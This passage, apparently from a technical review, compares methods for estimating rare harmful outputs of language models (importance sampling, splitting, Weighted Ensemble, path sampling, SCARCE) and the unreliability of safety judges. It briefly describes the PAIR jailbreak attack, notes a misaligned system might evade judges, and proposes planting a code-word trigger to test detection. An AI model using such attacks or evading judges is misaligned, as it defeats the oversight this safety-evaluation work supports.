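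The straight line is an observed pattern with no theory behind it, and it may not hold if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the target model gives one kind of harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and another kind once in a million, while the altered model gives almost only the second kind. As the altered model's share grows, only the second kind becomes common enough to measure. Extending the line back to the target model would then give an estimate of one in a million, although the true rate is 11 times higher. Importance sampling is also likely to miss the first kind in any sample of practical size, but if one turns up, its large weight is a sign that something is wrong, whereas logit path extrapolation would count it like any other harmful answer.

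However, extrapolation avoids importance weights, which become very unequal in long answers. The tester only needs a pass or fail result for each blend, so the same procedure could cover a whole conversation or an automated search for harmful answers.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What is rare | Access needed | Smallest probability checked | Model size | Reported saving over plain sampling |
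|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input search (ITGIS, MHIS) | Input | Gradients | 10⁻⁹ | 1 to 4 layers | No single figure; errors of 4 to 8 times where plain sampling finds almost nothing |
| Activation extrapolation (QLD) | Input | Activations | 10⁻⁹ | 1 to 4 layers | No single figure; errors of 7 to 9 times |
| Altered model with tuned mixing and switching | Output | Weights | About 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 14 billion parameters | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
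| Iterative unalignment | Output | Weights, plus training | 10⁻⁹ | 0.12 and 2.6 billion parameters | Median of 5,670 times less computing below 10⁻⁷; a loss for common events |
| Logit path extrapolation | Output | Logits of the target and an altered model | About 10⁻⁵ | 4 billion parameters | Up to 30 times fewer samples, for ranking prompts |

The savings measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Plain sampling needs more samples as events become rarer, so a method tested at 10⁻⁸ has far more room to improve on it than one tested at 10⁻⁴. The checks below 10⁻⁵ all concern events that a program can recognise exactly, such as the appearance of a token. Where a judge had to decide whether an answer was harmful, the researchers could only count failures in 10,000 or 100,000 answers, so they couldn't check estimates for failures too rare to show up in samples of that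 size.

None of these experiments covers a failure that needs both a rare query and a rare answer. Suppose one query in 10,000 is dangerous and draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, for an overall rate of 10⁻⁸. If one proposal made the dangerous queries 1,000 times as common and another made the harmful answers 1,000 times as common, about one sample in 100 would be a failure, and each failure would have a weight of one millionth. Angell and colleagues suggest a similar combination of their estimates with a search over queries. Both proposals would need to cover the failure, because even a perfect proposal for answers can't help if the tester never draws the dangerous query.

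## Can a rare failure be reached in stages?

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution whose samples fail often, and finding one can be the hardest part. Splitting starts from ordinary samples and moves toward the failure through successive levels of a score, s.

Suppose there are six levels, from L₁ up to L₆, where L₆ marks the failure. Any outcome that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so the levels are nested and

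P(s ≥ L₆) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L₆, given s ≥ L₅).

The tester estimates P(s ≥ L₁) as the fraction of an ordinary sample that reaches L₁. Estimating the next factor requires a sample of outcomes that have all reached L₁, so the tester discards every outcome below L₁ and copies the rest until the sample is back to its original size. The tester then makes small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that would take it back below L₁. A further acceptance rule, like the one in Wu and Hilton's random walk through inputs, keeps the outcomes in the proportions that the system would produce. The tester repeats these steps to get from L₁ to L₂, and so on.

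Suppose a system fails when a normally distributed value Z exceeds 4.75, which happens about once in a million draws. The tester draws 1,000 values and sets L₁ at about 1.28, the level that the top 100 exceed. Copying each of those 100 values about ten times and moving the copies gives 1,000 values above 1.28, and about 100 of these exceed 2.33. The next levels fall near 3.09, 3.72 and 4.26, and about 100 of the sixth set of values exceed 4.75. The estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶, from 6,000 values.

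If all the values were independent, the estimate would have a typical error of about 23%, and plain sampling would need 18.5 million draws to match it. The copies aren't independent, because a copy that has barely moved is nearly the same as its parent. If each copy needs ten moves to become effectively independent of its parent, the tester has to calculate about 51,000 values, still about 360 times fewer than with plain sampling.

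### What the score has to do

The score has to rise gradually, because a yes-or-no score would give every outcome short of failure the same value and the tester couldn't choose which to keep. It should also give similar values to outcomes with similar chances of ending in failure, which is much harder to arrange.

Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, by either a familiar route or an obscure one. Only one in 1,000 outcomes that reach L₁ is on the obscure route, but that route accounts for 90% of failures. A first sample of 1,000 has about 100 survivors, and about 90% of the time none of them is on the obscure route. Unless a later move crosses over to that route, the final estimate is about 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true value. In most of the other runs, a single survivor on the obscure route makes the estimate about nine times too high, so the method is correct on average.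 Five repeated runs would all miss the obscure route about 60% of the time, and their close agreement would look like evidence of accuracy.

The score is misleading in this example because all outcomes at L₁ get the same score, although those on the obscure route are about 9,000 times as likely to fail. The ideal score would be the probability of eventual failure, which nobody knows in advance.

Structural engineers have used a version of splitting called subset simulation since Au and Beck introduced it in 2001. Webb and colleagues applied splitting to neural networks in 2019 to estimate how often random changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it. A tester can change an image slightly by adjusting its pixels. Text is harder, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out, because it consists of separate tokens that can't be changed slightly.

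### Splitting among activations

That paper's method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), avoids the problem by changing a model's activations instead of its input. Like Wu and Hilton's benchmark, it estimates how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice. The score is the logit margin, which is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, and the target becomes the top choice when the margin reaches zero.

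The tester first records the activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs and rescales them to remove correlations, as in Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method, QLD. GA-AMLS then treats the 512 numbers in the rescaled activations as independent and fits a Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, to each one.

Splitting then uses 2,000 activations and keeps the top 40% at each level. Each move adds random noise to an activation and pulls it slightly towards values that the fitted distribution makes more probable. The gradient for this pull comes from the fitted distribution, not from the score, so the pull keeps the activations realistic while the rising levels drive them towards the target. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. With 900 moves per activation at each level, one token requires about 41 million moves.

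Wu and Hilton's search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD tended to overestimate them. GA-AMLS mostly avoided both problems, although whether it beats QLD depends on how heavily the comparison penalises underestimates. (The researchers also corrected an error in the public code for QLD, which improved its results over those that Wu and Hilton had reported.)

The estimates for individual tokens were still unreliable. Repeated runs for the same token typically differed by no more than about 25%, but the standard deviation of the error across tokens ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 powers of ten (a factor of 5 to more than 1,000), depending on the model and the type of input. The tests deliberately included some tokens that an earlier run had badly underestimated, but a tester who judged an estimate's accuracy by repeating the run would still be far too confident.

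Most of the worst errors seem to come from the fitted distribution. GA-AMLS estimates how often the model would output the target token if activations followed that distribution. More computation can't correct a wrong fit. The researchers varied the weight of the assumed tail for 12 tokens in the two-layer model, with random hexadecimal characters as input.

| Assumed tail | Tokens underestimated at least 1,000-fold |
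|---|---|
| t distribution, 3 degrees of freedom (heaviest) | 0 of 12 |
| t distribution, 5 degrees of freedom (default) | 1 of 12 |
| t distribution, 10 degrees of freedom | 6 of 12 |
| Normal distribution (lightest) | 11 of 12 |

The choice made little difference for two other types of input. The recorded activations contain little information about the region where the failures lie, so the tester faces much the same difficulty as with the tail shape in extreme value theory. The researchers chose the default using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are common enough to count directly, but the same tail may not suit rarer ones. The moves may also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

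GA-AMLS took nearly seven minutes per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD and one to two minutes for the search methods. The researchers have not tried GA-AMLS on models with more than four layers or on failures that take more than one token.

### Copying promising beginnings

When the query is fixed and the answer is random, a tester can pause a group of half-written answers, copy the ones that seem more likely to lead to the failure, and let the model continue. The copies continue differently because the model draws each new token at random, so the tester doesn't need to design a way to vary them. Huber and Kim introduced this approach, called Weighted Ensemble sampling, in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models.

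Suppose the tester starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, 95 look ordinary and five look promising. The tester puts the two groups into separate bins and fills 50 places in each bin by drawing at random from its answers in proportion to their weights. The 50 ordinary copies share a weight of 0.95, or 0.019 each, and the 50 promising copies share 0.05, or 0.001 each. The model then continues all 100 answers until the next pause. At the end, the tester adds up the weights of the answers that failed.

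This estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, because every token comes from the original model and each bin keeps its total weight. But badly chosen bins can make the estimate vary more from run to run than one from plain sampling.

Unfinished answers can be scored in the same way as finished ones, but the score contains little information early on, because an answer that ends badly may begin harmlessly. Liu and colleagues therefore first group the beginnings of answers by the similarity of the model's internal activations, and switch to the score later.

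A test of this method used toxic stories from TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. For one prompt, a classifier marked about 1.24 in 100,000 stories as toxic. Each run used 14,336 samples. Plain sampling with that many samples would find no toxic story about 84% of the time.

| Basis for the bins | Runs with an estimate of zero | Samples plain sampling needs for each Weighted Ensemble sample |
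|---|---|---|
| Activations, then toxicity score (best version) | 3% | 2.16 |
| Toxicity score throughout | 6% | 0.38 |
| Random | 91% | 0.18 |

Using the toxicity score throughout produced the highest share of toxic stories, at 97% of the final samples compared with 77% for the best version. But it needed more than twice as many samples as plain sampling to reach the same precision. A method can therefore produce many failures and still give a poor estimate, particularly when many of those failures continue the same few beginnings.

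Even the best version was imprecise. Its estimates had a standard deviation across runs of 2.00 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability being estimated. Their average over 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference value, but the reference value is uncertain by about 28% because it comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million samples.

Liu and colleagues also compared two methods that use proposals, including the one by Angell and colleagues. They do not report savings for these methods, but applying the same calculation to the reported spreads gives 0.47 and 0.62, so neither beat plain sampling on this prompt. Because the estimates are so skewed, 40 runs are too few to establish any of these ratios firmly.

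A second test used harmful requests from StrongREJECT. In the three categories in the main results, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer between 0.25% and 3.8% of the time. With 1,024 samples per run, the version that uses activations had average errors of 14% to 26%, while Angell and colleagues' method had errors of 31% to 129%. But these failures are common enough for plain sampling to work. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, as they are in the story test, Weighted Ensemble was clearly more precise than plain sampling only in the rarest category, and that comparison is based on five runs.

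Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures about 6.6 times as common, and recalculated the estimates from the same samples. The Weighted Ensemble versions that use activations stayed within about 2% of the reference. The two proposal methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because a proposal tuned to the original failures rarely produces the newly included failures. A developer who revises a safety policy could reuse old Weighted Ensemble runs instead of sampling again.

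### Regrowing the end of a text

Dorman and colleagues work with finished texts and a method from statistical physics. Let φ(x) be the score of a text x and p(x) its probability under the model. They define a tilted distribution,

p_λ(x) = p(x) e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ),

where λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt and Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A negative λ makes texts with high scores more common, and λ = 0 gives back the original model.

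Transition path sampling is a way to sample from a tilted distribution, which can't be done directly. The method starts with a finished text, picks a random point in it, discards everything after that point and has the model write a new ending. If the score changes by Δφ, the method accepts the new version with probability e^(−λΔφ), or with certainty if that expression exceeds 1. With λ = −1, for example, a version that scores 2 points lower has a 14% chance of acceptance. Because the model writes the new ending, its token probabilities cancel out of the rule. A tester therefore needs only the score and a way to make the model continue a text, which an outsider might have without access to the weights.

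The researchers increase the tilt in ten steps, starting each from the text where the last one stopped, so the texts gradually become more extreme. Runs with neighbouring values of λ cover overlapping ranges of scores. Comparing the runs where they overlap shows how much rarer one range is than the next, and a chain of these comparisons links the most extreme range to the original model. This resembles the product of conditional probabilities in splitting, with overlapping ranges in place of nested levels.

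A procedure called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio makes all the comparisons at once. It solves a set of equations for the constants Z, then gives each sampled text the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σⱼ [αⱼ e^(−λⱼφ(x)) / Z(λⱼ)],

where αⱼ is the share of the samples that came from run j. The total includes 200,000 ordinary samples with no tilt.

Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M. They scored 100-token continuations of one prompt by the logarithm of the text's probability and, separately, by the automated readability index, which rises with word and sentence length. An index of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six and an index of 14 to a university student, so a high value counts as a failure for a model meant to write for young children.

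Dorman and colleagues used 8 million generations to obtain texts with properties that they estimate occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Plain sampling with about the same number of tokens produced 4.2 million texts, too few to learn anything about events much rarer than one in a million.

They calculated 96% confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole chains of texts. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from plain sampling. But the intervals describe how much the chains differ, so they would miss an error that all the chains share. Some tail estimates differed by nearly their full value from those calculated using only the first half of each chain. The researchers conclude that the tail values are probably right to the nearest order of magnitude. No one could check an estimate of one in a hundred trillion by plain sampling,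 even for a model this small.

At strong tilts, the chains often got stuck on one extreme text because almost any new ending was less extreme and failed the acceptance test. Many of the hardest texts to read were strings of repeated syllables, yet the model assigned them a high probability. This finding was also useful, since a developer could count repeated tokens as the model writes and stop such an answer early.

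Tilting would also be difficult in safety testing because a judge often returns only "safe" or "unsafe", and the tilt can't act gradually on two values. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a graded substitute, such as a count of words that often appear in unsafe answers. But a text could be unsafe without containing any of those words, so testers can miss a route to failure because of the substitute they chose, as they can with a misleading score in splitting.

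### Violations across a population of users

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to learn a suitable score from examples. They collect answers that a judge has marked as violations or as acceptable, and take a neural network's internal representation of each answer, called its embedding. The score is how far an embedding lies in the direction of the violations. Ordinary subset simulation then sets the levels so that 10% of the samples pass each one.

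Their threat model is a fleet of users in which a share η (eta) is hostile. The hostile users all follow PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request over up to 20 turns to get past another model's safeguards. The other users are harmless, and the researchers assume that they cause practically no violations. The chance of a violation at a given turn is then

η × (the attack's success rate at that turn).

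The attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B between 5% and 25% of the time. If one user in 1,000 is hostile, the chance of a violation is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴.

The rarity in this experiment comes entirely from multiplying by η. A tester could measure a success rate of 5% to 25% with a few hundred plain attempts, then multiply by η by hand. The formula leaves out differences between attackers and accidental violations by ordinary users. Wang and colleagues describe it as a scaling rule, not a model of how users behave.

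The learned score doesn't separate violations from acceptable answers perfectly, so the researchers estimate the probability of a substitute event, a score above a chosen threshold, and correct it:

P(violation) = P(high score) × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that score highly. Multiplying the probability of a high score by precision and dividing by recall gives the corrected estimate of the probability of a violation. With a high-score probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.25, this estimate is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

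With the best score, the estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, for hostile shares from one in 1,000 to one in ten. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The formula is an identity, so if the correction and the reference come from the same labelled answers, they have to agree apart from sampling error. For a different style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%. The error fell to 2.9% after the researchers recalculated the correction with labelled examples of the new attack. A developer can't do this for an attack that nobody has tried yet, because there are no examples to label.

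The choice of score mattered too. One score ranked among the five best in a test on handwritten digits but had an average error of 56.6% on the language model. The digit test measured how often random changes to an image altered a classifier's answer, and its reference value was more reliable because it came from a million changes per image. Five learned scores gave average estimates very close to the true 0.40%, while a conventional version of subset simulation gave 0.96%. However, plain sampling needs only 25,000 draws to estimate a rate of 0.40% with an error of 10%, so this test supports the method's accuracy on a fairly common failure but not its value for rare ones.

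Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds at every level, even if the tester stops early. Under their assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is 20 or more times the true probability. The guarantee limits only overestimates, so a developer who gets a reassuringly low estimate can't use the guarantee to judge how much higher the true risk might be.

### Which method suits which problem

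| Method | Access needed | Dependence on the score | Main source of bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | Final activations and logits | Low, since the target token defines the score | A wrong fitted distribution | 300 to 400 times slower than QLD |
| Weighted Ensemble | Continuing partial answers; activations for the best results | High: a poor score makes estimates erratic but not biased | None in theory | At best about half the samples of plain sampling in the main story test |
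| Path sampling with combined runs | Continuing partial answers | High: needs a graded score | Chains that are stuck or too short | About 8 million texts for each score, on one prompt |
| SCARCE | Embeddings and labelled violations | High: average errors from 2.6% to 56.6% | A correction based on different attacks | Accuracy levelled off at about 50,000 samples per level |

Weighted Ensemble has the strongest theoretical guarantee but the smallest demonstrated efficiency gain. Path sampling reached by far the lowest probabilities, but only for text properties that a formula can score exactly. For the probability of harmful answers, none of the four methods has a checked estimate below about 10⁻⁵. The checks on importance sampling stopped at roughly the same level.

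None of these experiments tested an agent on a long task. GA-AMLS covered one token and path sampling covered 100. SCARCE used conversations of up to 20 turns but estimated the risk at each turn separately. Path sampling would work poorly on longer runs because it rarely changes the beginning. In a run of 10,000 tokens, only 1% of random cuts would fall within the first 100, and a new version generated from that early in the run would usually lose whatever made the old one extreme.

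Weighted Ensemble looks easier to extend, since the tester only has to pause the agent, copy it and let it continue. But the copy must include everything the agent has changed, such as files and accounts, which is possible in a simulated environment but not on a live website. The tester also needs a score that measures, partway through a task, whether the agent is moving toward a failure.

When the early steps can't change, repeated copying also leaves few distinct versions of them. In the six-level example, the 100 final failures would descend from only about 29 of the 100 outcomes that survived the first level, even if all 100 had equal chances. If an agent has to misread an instruction in its first minute to fail an hour later, the test would need many more starting runs, because copying later in the task can't create a misreading that none of the original runs contained.

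## How can an estimate of a rare failure be checked?

Tail forecasts, importance sampling and splitting exist to estimate failure probabilities too small to measure by sampling answers and counting failures, so nobody can check their smallest estimates that way either. At a thousand answers a second, confirming a probability of 10⁻¹² to within 10% would take about 3,200 years.

### Where direct counts stop

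Angell and colleagues compared their importance-sampling estimates with 10,000 ordinary answers per query, which is too few to check their smallest estimate, 5 × 10⁻¹². If none of a query's 10,000 answers is harmful, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the probability of a harmful answer is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and estimates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹² would both fit that result. If one answer is harmful, the 95% confidence interval still runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴.

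The comparison left out queries with no observed failure, so the counted rates of the rarest remaining queries would tend to be too high. If the true probabilities were 10⁻⁵ and the counted rates 10⁻⁴, an accurate method would seem ten times too low, and a method that was ten times too high would seem accurate. The exclusion can also hide obvious errors. If a method gave a probability of 0.01 to a query that drew no harmful answers, the estimate would almost certainly be wrong, because about 100 harmful answers should have appeared, but the comparison would omit that query.

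Angell and colleagues also raised every estimate below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ before comparing it with the counted rate. An estimate of 10⁻¹² for a query with a counted rate of 10⁻⁴ would therefore appear to be off by two powers of ten instead of eight.

A tester can avoid these problems by grouping queries by their estimates, regardless of what the plain samples showed. If 200 queries have estimates near 10⁻⁵, then 10,000 answers to each should contain about 20 failures in total. A total of two would show that the estimates are too high on average. Pooling can't show which estimates are wrong. It is also less useful for much rarer failures, since at 10⁻⁸ the expected number in the same two million answers is only 0.02.

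More recent work has been checked down to a similar limit, probabilities of about 10⁻⁵. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimated how often a model makes a coding mistake that fine-tuning had made rare, such as comparing secret tokens in an insecure way. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, which could take hundreds of thousands of answers.

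The reference values in Wu and Hilton's benchmark of rare tokens come from 4.3 billion inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu) calculates that these values have a standard error of about 5% for a probability of 10⁻⁷, 15% for 10⁻⁸ and 48% for 10⁻⁹. These errors are small compared with those of the methods being tested, but they can change a close ranking. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates alike, the splitting method GA-AMLS did as well as or better than the activation-extrapolation method QLD across all the tokens. After Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 times, or fewer than 50, GA-AMLS no longer had a consistent lead.

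### Scoring an estimate

The simplest score is the error in powers of ten, the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the estimate and the true probability. Researchers usually square this error and average it over many events. The squared error is the same for a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate, although an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous system and an overestimate may only cause a delay.

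The Itakura-Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used alongside the squared error, punishes underestimates more. If R is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

R − ln R − 1.

The loss is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate (R = 10) and 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate (R = 0.1).

Neither score can handle an estimate of zero, which gives an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton relied on their fitted correction to remove the zeros. Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, which stays finite without such a correction. For a true probability P and an estimate E, it is

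P^(α−2) × ∫ (t − P)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from P to E.

The integral adds up the distance from the true value over the range between the true value and the estimate. α controls how much more the score penalizes underestimates than overestimates, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. With ε = 0, the score penalizes both kinds of error equally at α = 1.5 and equals the Itakura-Saito loss at α = 2. Another parameter can give rarer events more weight in the average.

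| Error in the estimate | Squared error in powers of ten | SPB, α = 1.5 | Itakura-Saito (SPB, α = 2) | SPB, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 1 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 284 |
| 10 times too high | 1 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 100 times too low | 4 | 16 | 94 | 328,000 |
| 100 times too high | 4 | 16 | 3.6 | 0.17 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods, about 2 for overseeing ordinary products, and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. Which method performs best depends on α. The next table gives average losses over eight types of input, where lower is better.

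| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD tends to overestimate, which adds little to the loss at α = 2. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but underestimates badly for some tokens, and at α = 2 the loss from a severe underestimate roughly equals the factor by which it is too low. On the two-layer model, one type of input, random hexadecimal characters, accounts for about 90% of each method's average loss.

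The search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, did worse than both at either setting. This reverses Wu and Hilton's ranking, partly because the QLD code has been fixed and partly because the search methods no longer benefit from the correction that replaced their estimates of zero.

A method can score well at α = 2 without being useful. Reporting a probability of 100% for every token would give a loss of at most 20 per token, since the true probabilities are at least 10⁻⁹. That would beat both methods on the two larger models. At α = 4, the loss from any overestimate, however large, is less than 0.17, about the same as for an estimate that is a third too low.

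The reversal occurs partly because the two error measures favor different estimates. Suppose a tester's uncertainty about a probability follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. Reporting the middle of the curve minimizes the expected squared error in powers of ten, while reporting the average probability, which is 14 times higher, minimizes the expected Itakura-Saito loss. A developer who wants to know how many failures to expect also needs the average. Testers can therefore raise the estimates of a method that errs in both directions, if they know how large its errors usually are. QLD's upward bias gives some protection in an audit where an underestimate would be disastrous, but the size of the bias varies between tokens, so it isn't a known safety margin.

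### When the judge makes mistakes

All of these comparisons assume the tester can recognise a failure. This is easy when the failure is a particular token, but for harmful answers the tester usually relies on a judge. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. In a billion answers, it will flag 900 of the 1,000 real failures and about 100,000 harmless answers. About 99% of the flags are false, and the reported failure rate is about 100 times the true rate. If the developer halved the true rate, the number of flags would fall by less than 0.5%.

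Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, which uses a language model to label samples of what its users see. When violations make up 0.1% of views and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of all flags are false. Missed violations affect the estimate less, since missing 10% of them makes the estimate only 10% too low. Pinterest therefore tunes its instructions to the model mainly to reduce false flags.

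Importance sampling doesn't remove the problem, because it estimates the probability that the judge flags an answer, whether or not the flag is right. Suppose 1,000 samples from an altered model include 300 real failures, each with a weight of one millionth. The estimate is 3 × 10⁻⁷. If the judge also flags one ordinary refusal with a weight of 1, the estimate rises to about 10⁻³, more than 3,000 times higher. A person should read the flagged answers with the largest weights before anyone relies on the estimate. Pinterest does something similar when its figures jump unexpectedly, sending the items that most influence the estimate to experts.

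Angell and colleagues' comparison couldn't reveal errors of this kind because the same judge graded both the importance samples and the plain samples. They acknowledge that judges are fallible and that a capable misaligned system might evade them.

### How often judges are wrong

The largest recent audit is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 answers that models gave under attack. A judge trained for the StrongREJECT benchmark, the same one that Angell and colleagues used, had flagged them all as harmful. The human labelers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. Four other judges performed only slightly better than chance on a balanced subset.

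These results don't give the judges' error rates on ordinary answers. The audit left out everything the first judge had passed as safe, including all the easy refusals, so the only harmless answers left were ones it had wrongly flagged. For the same reason, the audit can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. Angell and colleagues used no attacks, so the 22% doesn't apply directly to their estimates, but it is a reason to have people check a sample of their flagged answers. Using several judges is not enough, because on some behaviours in the audit they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

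Smaller checks differ on which error is more common. In *SARSteer* (2025), the judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 harmless answers and missed only 3 of 186 harmful ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but these are shares of all 270 answers checked. The counts imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless answers and missed about 13% of the harmful ones. In *UDHRBench* (2026), three judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, one by up to 20 to 1.

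A judge's accuracy also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at recognising explicit content, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reported a more favourable result, with a Claude model and a human annotator agreeing closely on 185 answers (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

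These samples are all too small for work on rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly flags fewer than one harmless answer in 10,000, people would have to check about 30,000 harmless answers and find none wrongly flagged.

### Correcting for the judge

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 gives the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

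In the example, the flag rate is 1.009 × 10⁻⁴, and subtracting the false-flag rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ leaves 9 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing by about 0.9 gives the correct failure rate, one in a million. But if the tester's estimate of the false-flag rate is 2% too high, the corrected failure rate is negative. This can also happen with more common failures. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates were negative on a dataset where the false-flag rate was estimated from only three labels.

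*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the test and the judge's error rates. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That is precise enough for a model that answers half its questions correctly. But for the one-in-a-million failure, about 12 billion human labels would be needed to estimate the judge's false-flag rate precisely enough to keep the error in the failure rate to 10%. Having people review every answer, without the judge, would take only about 100 million labels.

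Reviewing only the flagged answers takes far less time. A sample of 111 million answers would contain about 111 failures, and the judge would flag 100 of them along with 11,100 harmless answers. If each flag took two minutes to review, people could check them all and remove the false ones in about 370 hours.

This leaves the failures that the judge missed. If people review 1,000 unflagged answers and find no failure, they can conclude only that missed failures make up less than 0.3% of answers, a limit 3,000 times the one-in-a-million rate they want to measure. Lowering the limit to that rate would take three million reviews, or about 100,000 hours. A tester may need fewer reviews by choosing unflagged answers with borderline scores from the judge, but this won't find failures that were scored as clearly safe. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026)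 used human reviewers to check both flagged and unflagged records from each benchmark. Even with extra flagged records in the sample, it struggled to reach its target of 100 confirmed violations, so its estimates of how many the scanner caught were imprecise.

An easier way to estimate the catch rate is to give the judge a few hundred answers that people have already confirmed as harmful, perhaps from an altered model. This assumes that the judge is equally good at recognising the target model's failures. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that judges' accuracy in marking biology exam answers varied widely with the model that wrote them. One judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting one model's results with the judge's error rates on another can even reverse which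 model appears better.

### Checks for an estimate beyond the reach of counting

When a failure is too rare to count directly, a developer can still look for signs that an estimate is wrong. The easiest check is to hold back data and forecast it. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the developer can fit the tail to 100 of them and forecast the highest elicitation probability among the other 900, then repeat this with other random splits. Variants of the same request should stay on the same side of each split. These splits test only a ninefold extrapolation, so the developer should also try shorter extrapolations and see whether the error grows with their length. Repeated splits reuse the same queries, so 200 splits provide much weaker evidence than 200 separate tests.

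The developer should then vary the number of points in the fit, for example using the 5, 10, 20 and 40 highest scores. The forecast will vary somewhat by chance, but a steady shift in one direction as points are added suggests that the tail bends. If the ten highest scores imply that one query in 2.4 billion has an even chance of failing, and the 20 highest imply one in 36 million, the developer should report both figures. The same check applies to extrapolation from altered models. Reichherzer and colleagues drew a straight line through four points and came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, although the line already failed to fit at higher failure rates. They attribute part of this accuracy to luck.

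Next, the developer can repeat the estimate with a different proposal or score. Repeating the same method reveals little, as the repeated runs of GA-AMLS showed. Reichherzer and colleagues calculate two estimates, one by importance sampling and one by extrapolating from how the probability of each sampled failure changes as the model is altered. Importance sampling was more accurate when the failure took a single form, but when there were several forms it sometimes made large errors that extrapolation avoided. A wide gap between two estimates shows that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, especially here, because both use the same sampled failures and can't account for a form missing from that sample.

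A more demanding check is to plant a rare failure and see whether the method finds it. A colleague could train a copy of the model to give a harmless code word in response to one unusual kind of query, then mix such queries into the test pool at a rate of one in 10,000. The colleague knows the true rate, a program can recognise the code word without error, and the tester doesn't know what to look for. One success proves little, and even a method that finds ten out of ten planted failures could still miss up to 26% of failures like them, at 95% confidence. Real failures may also be harder to find than the planted ones.

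The developer should report an interval with the estimate that accounts for uncertainty about the judge and the spread between different fits and proposals. If the method found no failures, the developer should report an upper limit instead of zero. The developer can test the intervals on more common failures, which it can count directly. About 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true rate, and if far fewer do, the intervals for rarer failures are probably too narrow as well.

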